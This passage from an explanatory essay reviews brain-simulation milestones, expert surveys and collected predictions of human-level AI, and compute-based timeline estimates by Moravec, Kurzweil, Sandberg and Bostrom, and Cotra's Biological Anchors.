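Research on fruit flies gives more direct evidence that the wiring matters. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), whose work Zanichelli and colleagues review, built a model of part of the fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons. They took the connections from electron microscope images and trained the remaining settings on film clips until the model could detect motion. The model's neurons then responded to the direction of motion much as the fly's do. The result depended strongly on using the correct wiring and knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

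Large simulations still have scientific uses. Einevoll (2019) argues that they will probably be indispensable for connecting what single neurons do with what whole brain systems do, and researchers need them to study how activity spreads through a large network. But the number of neurons in a simulation doesn't measure progress towards a working brain.

### The largest runs since 2012

Some later teams tried to match biological data as well as size. In 2021 Yamazaki's group simulated 68 billion neurons of the human cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The group tested the model on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and one type of neuron fired at rates within the range recorded in animals.

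Lu and colleagues went further in 2023 with their Digital Twin Brain, which has 86 billion point neurons. They took its wiring from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 mm wide. Each cube contains about two million neurons on average, so the scans cannot show which individual neurons connect. The team adjusted the model until its simulated scan signals resembled real ones, so the correlation of 0.75 it reached across the cortex is less impressive than it sounds. They also trained the model to predict how people rated emotional images. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings, accounting for about 43 percent of the variation, but a much smaller statistical model might have done as well.

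The most detailed of the large runs came in November 2025, when researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with many compartments in each neuron. The simulation had 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers helped to lead the work. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that it ran about 32 times slower than a living mouse brain. The simulated cortex was at rest, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, rightly described the work to GeekWire (2025) as "a technical milestone".

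The table also includes a 2013 run on Japan's K computer. Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer Used to Create Giant Neuronal Network Simulation* describes the run as a test of the limits of the software and the machine.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1 quadrillion | Simplified, several types | 4.3 million | Produced brain-like rhythms |
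| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | About 9 trillion | Point | 83–1,000 | Passed on a stimulus |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Abstract units for a chip | 1,542 | Tested a chip design |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 2,400 | Tested software and machine |
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | Up to 1 billion by design | Varies | Point | 1 by design | Runs other researchers' models |
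| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 | Matched firing rates in an eye reflex |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65–119 | Partly predicted image ratings |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | About 32 | Simulated activity at rest |

In 2009, IBM's team wrote that a near real-time simulation on the scale of the human cortex "may become possible" in 2019, on a computer with a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOPS and 4 petabytes of memory. In 2023 the Digital Twin Brain was still at least 65 times too slow, so the forecast was too early even though it concerned only size and speed.

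### A fly brain that responds to sugar

During the 2009 dispute, IEEE Spectrum wrote that nobody could yet simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues simulated much of this reaction with a model of about 127,400 neurons. IBM's largest run had roughly four million times as many.

Unlike the earlier teams, they had a nearly complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. Researchers had cut the brain into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The diagram contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. By September 2025 researchers had also released the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

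Shiu and colleagues used point neurons and a simple rule for the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j:

wᵢⱼ = W · sᵢ · nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from i to j in the wiring diagram, and sᵢ is +1 if neuron i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only number the team had to fit. They chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

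With W fixed, they used the model to predict which other neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular neurons. Of the 164 predictions they compared with experiments on real flies, 91 percent were correct. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report this score, but the predictions concern named neurons, so other laboratories can test them. The model still leaves out a lot, including a body and most of the chemical signals that alter a fly's behaviour over longer periods. Its neurons are also silent until something stimulates them.

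Other teams have built simulated fly bodies. One, by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), walks and flies realistically, but its controller is an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies, not a model of the fly's brain. This example shows a weakness in Voss's robot test. A robot cat that behaved like a cat would be evidence of a capable machine, but its controller might have nothing in common with a cat's brain.

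### Measurement is now the bottleneck

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for smaller brains. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take 5 to 10 quadrillion FLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, yet nobody has emulated a mouse brain. For a human brain, they estimate about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and they expect memory and moving data between processors to be harder problems than raw speed.

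The data are much further away. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the cost today would be higher. Imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

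Even a perfect wiring diagram would not fully determine how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds. To learn this, researchers need recordings from living brains, preferably from the same animal whose wiring they later map. In a mouse, they can record about a million neurons at once, roughly 1 percent of its brain, but only at a speed that misses many individual spikes. In people, they can record hundreds. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang therefore proposes ranking brain models by how much of the brain their makers have measured, not by how many neurons they contain. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, Zhang says the important question is now how much of an individual living brain researchers can observe.

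### When a milestone is informative

A milestone is good evidence of progress towards a goal only if a team would be unlikely to reach it without that progress. Bayes' rule expresses this exactly. Let G be the claim that a field is close to its goal, and M the news that it has reached a milestone. Then

odds of G after M = odds of G before M × P(M | G) / P(M | not G)

Suppose an observer gives a 10 percent chance that researchers are close to a working simulated brain. A new record for the number of simulated neurons has perhaps a 95 percent chance of occurring if they are close and 90 percent if they are not, because faster computers arrive either way. The record should raise the observer's estimate only to about 10.5 percent. Now suppose a model built from a mouse's measured wiring learns its way through a maze, which has a 60 percent chance of happening if researchers are close and 2 percent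 if they are not. That should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 77 percent. These probabilities are invented, but the two results differ almost entirely because the neuron record is far more likely than the maze result when researchers are not close.

Forecasters could see from the start that later teams could reach high neuron counts without understanding the brain any better, because Izhikevich had already reached human scale with 27 processors and a model that had no way to learn. The fly model's predictions are much stronger evidence of understanding, because a model with the wrong wiring would probably have failed most of the tests. But they are evidence about flies, and extending the method to mammals depends on measurements that nobody can yet make.

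The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Observers can judge sooner than that whether the field is on course. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, and testing whether a model predicts an animal's behaviour and its responses when researchers switch particular neurons on or off.

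## Collected predictions and expert surveys

Goertzel, Voss and Markram were founders forecasting their own projects. To study AI forecasts more broadly, researchers have collected predictions that people chose to publish and surveyed AI experts. The two methods reach different people, which affects the predicted dates.

### Ninety-five published predictions

The best-known collection comes from the Singularity Institute, which paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature back to 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

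People had expressed their predictions in different ways, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, so "between 2020 and 2040" became 2030. If someone named a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. Some people had predicted only a partial AI, or one far beyond human level. He left those dates unchanged because the set contained about as many of one kind as the other. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he invited readers to redo these conversions with their own rules. The set also includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he says he no longer stands by.

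The predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 percent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no advantage over other people and that recent forecasts might contain the same errors as the failed ones. They also mention a popular explanation for why researchers predict AI in about 20 years, which is that the date is close enough to make their work seem important but too distant to be proved wrong during their current careers.

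The collected predictions give little support to another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these placed AI within five years of it. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later version of the collection, a forecaster's age has almost no linear relationship with the predicted wait for AI (r = −0.017).

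The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. There were only fifteen failed predictions, and all of them had to be old or short-range, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. Two forecasts with the same time horizon also aren't necessarily equally wrong. A prediction made in 1960 that AI would arrive in 20 years was mistaken, but the same prediction made in 2010 could still come true by 2030.

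### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction. The entry "expert authority" meant that the prediction relied on expert intuition, the person's own or somebody else's, but Armstrong and Sotala had read the column as a list of experts. As a result, Goertzel and Hutter counted as non-experts, the magazine writer Brad Darrach counted as an expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data. Both authors have given up the 2012 paper's finding that AI experts forecast no better than laypeople.

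Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. AI Impacts found a similar difference after removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and survey results entered as one person's view, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted year when AI would become more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, and they can't show whether working on general AI makes people optimistic or whether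 optimists choose to work on it.

AI Impacts also compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys had medians 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three fell within the expected range, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the usual difference at about a decade. A likely reason is that people with surprising views are more eager to publish them, while surveys also reach people who would never have written about the subject.

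### How many independent voices

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that three groups had supplied 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70 percent. Five came from the first AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that a writer, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but a total of 65 leaves room for only 19.)

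People who discuss the future with one another tend to make the same mistakes, and this reduces the value of counting them. If n forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. Nobody has measured ρ for the mailing-list futurists, but if it were 0.5, the 18 of them would be worth about two.

Wang and Potter also found only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The collection therefore can't show that experts have put AI 20 years away in every decade since the 1950s. The searchers' contacts probably affected which predictions it includes, since the Singularity Institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collection lacked.

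He also warns against relying on some famous quotations. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting average human intelligence in a machine "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article has obvious errors, such as getting Alan Turing's first name wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good's failed forecasts are better documented. In 1962 he guessed that machines would transform science by 1978, 16 years later. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 24 years, in 1994, give or take ten years.

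Sceptics of that period gave few dates that can be checked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He was right about the following decades, but no count of dated forecasts includes him. Muehlhauser thinks it possible that most early AI scientists were closer to Shannon's view and had less reason to write it down.

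### Surveys before deep learning took over

A 1972 survey supports the suspicion that the optimism of a few leaders was not the general opinion. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent answered 20 years or less, 32 percent answered 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent answered more than 50 years. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected to wait more than 20 years. The first two groups were wrong, because no machine had reached that level by 2022. The third was right, although only success within 50 years could have proved it wrong.

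Muehlhauser knows of no other such survey until 2005. Several followed, with medians mostly around the middle of this century. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the median estimate for human-level AI was 2056. At AGI-09, the AGI researchers' 2009 conference, it was 2040, about two decades later than the date on Goertzel's 2011 roadmap. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert expected an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

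None of these median dates has arrived yet. But a reader in 2009 who took the survey results seriously would not have expected AGI in the 2010s, and so would have had good reason to doubt the companies' promises.

### The AI Impacts surveys and the effect of wording

In 2016 Grace emailed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) answered. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents, and in 2023 with 2,778 from a wider set of conferences and journals.

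Each time the survey ran, it asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other first took respondents through several specific jobs, then asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. In 2016, the median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. These answers are inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later in 2016 and 69 years later in 2023.

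Smaller changes of wording also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year when AI would have an even chance of reaching a certain standard in image recognition, and their median was 2020. Others gave the chance that it would do so by 2026, and their median was 50 percent. Alexander suspects that most respondents had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot.

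The headline date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent. The mean is 40 percent and the median is 20 percent, because the one high answer raises the mean much more than the median.

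The surveys also asked about 32 nearer milestones, which provide a better test. When Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecast and none came later, and several had already happened when they answered. The table shows some of the milestones, with the last one judged by what AI had done by late 2026.

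| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

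According to Alexander, people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a hard problem and give much the same one whenever anybody asks. If they had done only this, every predicted date would have been six years later in the second survey. The median change was three years, halfway between that and keeping the original dates. The 2016 group may therefore have looked accurate partly because AI happened to arrive when their usual waiting times ended.

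In mathematics, the researchers did bring their predicted date for journal-quality theorems forward by 29 years, but the new date was still at least 11 years too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in another AI Impacts survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Todd writes that an AI system appears to have solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result.

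The low response rates could have biased the surveys, since people with strong views may be more willing to answer. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But that check can't detect whether the people who replied held different opinions from similar researchers who didn't. A large sample also doesn't correct an error that most of its members share.

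### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. It repeatedly surveys the same computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect changed opinions than a change in who responded. Only about 6 percent of respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey had also answered in 2016. LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects.

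The Forecasting Research Institute's newest AGI forecast dates from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's year for AGI as 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

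The 2050 figure has a condition that is easy to miss. The panel first gave a median chance of 80 percent that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and the dates apply only if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median of the product.

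The question also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which means forecasting other people's opinions as well as machines. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported what the answers to an earlier LEAP question of this type meant, and corrected its report after readers objected in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI | Years ahead |
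|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | People at an AI conference | 2056 | 50 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | People at the AGI conference | 2040 | 31 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 (tasks), 2138 (occupations) | 45, 122 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 (tasks), 2164 (occupations) | 38, 142 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 (tasks), 2116 (occupations) | 24, 93 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

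The definitions differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the last column varies, and it would be constant if experts always put human-level AI 20 years away.

A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The institute started the panel partly to record the full range of their views, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 50 percent, and the most pessimistic quarter gave no more than 10 percent.

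Their written reasons are more informative than the numbers. Optimists cited gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a remark by DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One sceptic wrote that current AI could get new results from known techniques but seemed incapable of creative mathematics. That may have been true of the models of 2025, but it was a poor guide to what models could do a year later. Others pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. If the question depends on the award of the prize, these sceptics could still be right about 2027 even if the solution of September 2026 is correct. The median forecast of 10 percent therefore combined doubts about AI's mathematical ability with doubts about when the prize would be awarded, and readers cannot separate the two from the median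 alone.

A much smaller group expects faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This goal is narrower than LEAP's AGI, which covers every office occupation, and the group had six more months of evidence. Even so, the two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless AI spreads very slowly from research to other work. The group is also largely self-selected, like the futurists of the 1990s, so agreement among its members adds little to any one member's argument.

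### Forecasts that somebody has scored

Scored forecasts are better evidence, though most cover only a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

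Superforecasters and experts were both too cautious about AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2026) reports that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 percent to AI advances that then happened, and experts 24.6 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Using these averages as single forecasts gives the superforecasters 0.82 and the experts 0.57, while a forecaster who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25. But the comparison includes only advances that happened, which favours anyone who gave high probabilities. A full score would also count expected advances that did not happen.

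More recent forecasts have also underestimated progress. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, forecasters predicted the best score that AI would reach by the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 passed their median prediction by the end of 2024. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, expected a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did. The best score was 94 percent by September. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

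Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests and in mathematics, but Todd also notes that most were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. These underestimates are not independent, because one faster trend in AI progress would produce all of them. They are good evidence that forecasters were slow to notice the recent pace of progress, but weaker evidence that LEAP's date for AGI is decades too late.

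The forecasting website Metaculus has a longer history and gives more weight to users with good records. On 1,373 yes-or-no questions, its forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points, but on the 56 questions about AI the margin was only 0.88. Alexander describes how users moved the site's predicted date for general AI from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, delayed it by about 15 years for no clear reason, then brought it forward again in 2022.

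Few individuals have made enough dated predictions to score. Kurzweil is the main exception, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains a long list for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues examined the book's predictions as one of five cases, and concluded from the cases together that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Most of the 2009 predictions concerned computers and how people would use them, so even a high score would be only indirect evidence of how well he forecasts human-level AI. His best-known forecast about human-level AI is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's. Armstrong and Sotala praised this prediction because anyone can check it without having to interpret it first.

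Scores also depend on the grader's rules. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, then grades them himself. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that Benaich judged two of last year's ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong. The success rate is 20 percent if partly correct predictions count for nothing, 45 percent if they count as half, and 70 percent if they count in full. The newest list ends with the prediction "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so whoever grades it next year will first have to choose a definition.

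## Forecasts calculated from computing power

Some forecasters tried to replace opinion with arithmetic. They estimated how much computation a mind needs and how fast computers were improving, then solved for the year when computers would be powerful enough. If a mind needs C operations, current machines supply C₀, and the supply grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

t = log(C / C₀) / log(g)

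Making machines a million times more powerful takes 20 years if their power doubles every year and 40 if it doubles every two years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move these dates by only about three and seven years, respectively. A forecaster can therefore get that estimate badly wrong and still arrive at a useful date, provided the growth rate is right.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

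Hans Moravec started from a part of the nervous system that engineers had already roughly imitated. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one such feature. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, therefore put the retina's work at

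1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

Hans Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

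Moravec's estimate also depended on how he scaled up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his first figure, in the 1970s, was 10¹² operations per second, which he got by comparing switching in brains and circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

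His dates changed less than these figures. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s his target was 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, which he still expected by about 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed. This hardware forecast was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 with a peak speed of about 83 trillion operations per second, so $1,000 bought about half his target speed roughly seven years before the date he had forecast.

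Moravec expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. *Rise of the Robots* gave 2050 as the date by which robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence. But he thought a lack of computing power was the main thing holding AI back. From 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because falling prices led to cheaper machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles over long distances. His doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that the old computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The 1990s fit Moravec's view better, but AI methods also improved in those years, and their effect is hard to separate from that of faster computers.

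### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the number of connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains combined around 2049.

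An appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), rounds the figure to 10¹⁶ for a computer that reproduces what each brain region does. Modelling the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. Kurzweil fitted this curve to the computers of the twentieth century:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023 and 10¹⁹ around 2031, so a thousandfold increase in the requirement delays the date by only about eight years. Kurzweil used this to argue that even errors of several orders of magnitude would hardly affect his forecasts.

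Such errors make little difference only if growth in computing power keeps accelerating, as his curve assumes. At a steady tenfold increase every 6.4 years, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast date by 19 years. The acceleration did not last. In 2022 the RTX 4090 offered about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, about a hundredth of what the curve predicts for that year. The low-precision arithmetic that neural networks often use narrows the gap but does not close it.

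Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning behind them. Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the brains of all living people combined. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity, and he took this as the point of profound change. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion rather than a much smaller number.

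Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 also depended on software, since he regarded hardware as "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to get the software by studying the brain with scanners whose resolution was doubling every year. A list of his forecasts in Computerwoche includes computers simulating the entire human brain by 2025, but no simulation had come close to doing what a brain does by then. The Turing test date may still prove right, but the conversational machines of 2026 got their abilities from training on text in large data centres, not from the brain research and cheap computers Kurzweil expected.

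### How much of the brain to simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation lists published estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. The estimates differ mainly because the people who made them disagreed about which details of the brain matter, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculated a separate date for each level of detail.

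At the level of brain chemistry, for example, they divided the brain into 10¹⁶ small compartments and tracked 100 substances in each. Every substance needed 1,000 operations per step, with 10,000 steps per second:

10¹⁶ × 10² × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOPS

They then asked when $1 million would buy that speed. Prices of ordinary computers suggested a tenfold improvement every 6.4 years, while supercomputers suggested one every 3.7 years.

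| What the model includes | FLOPS needed | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Brain chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
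| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Most participants in the Oxford workshop thought the necessary level of detail was between individual spikes and brain chemistry, which gives dates from 2019 to 2087. A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrical detail is enough.

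They also explained that the plan depends on the brain having a level below which a simple summary can replace the details. Computers have such a level. A program can emulate an old computer without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because the machine's logic does not depend on the details of those currents. If the brain has no such level, a simulation at any practical level of detail will leave out something that affects behaviour, and the plan will fail.

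The dates are lower limits because they are based only on when somebody could afford the computer. The roadmap named computing power and the funding of large scanning facilities as the most likely causes of delay. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200–300 million, and the cost of paying people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons at another $7–21 billion. The corrections would therefore cost at least 20 times as much as the imaging, which nobody could have predicted from projections of computer speed.

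### Biological Anchors

Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom all calculated the computing power needed to run a mind. In deep learning, training a network takes far more computation than running it once. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose widespread use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She presented the estimate in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors.

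Nobody knew how much training such a model would need, so she estimated it in six ways, each using the human brain as a guide, and gave each estimate a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a summary with her feedback.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
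| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
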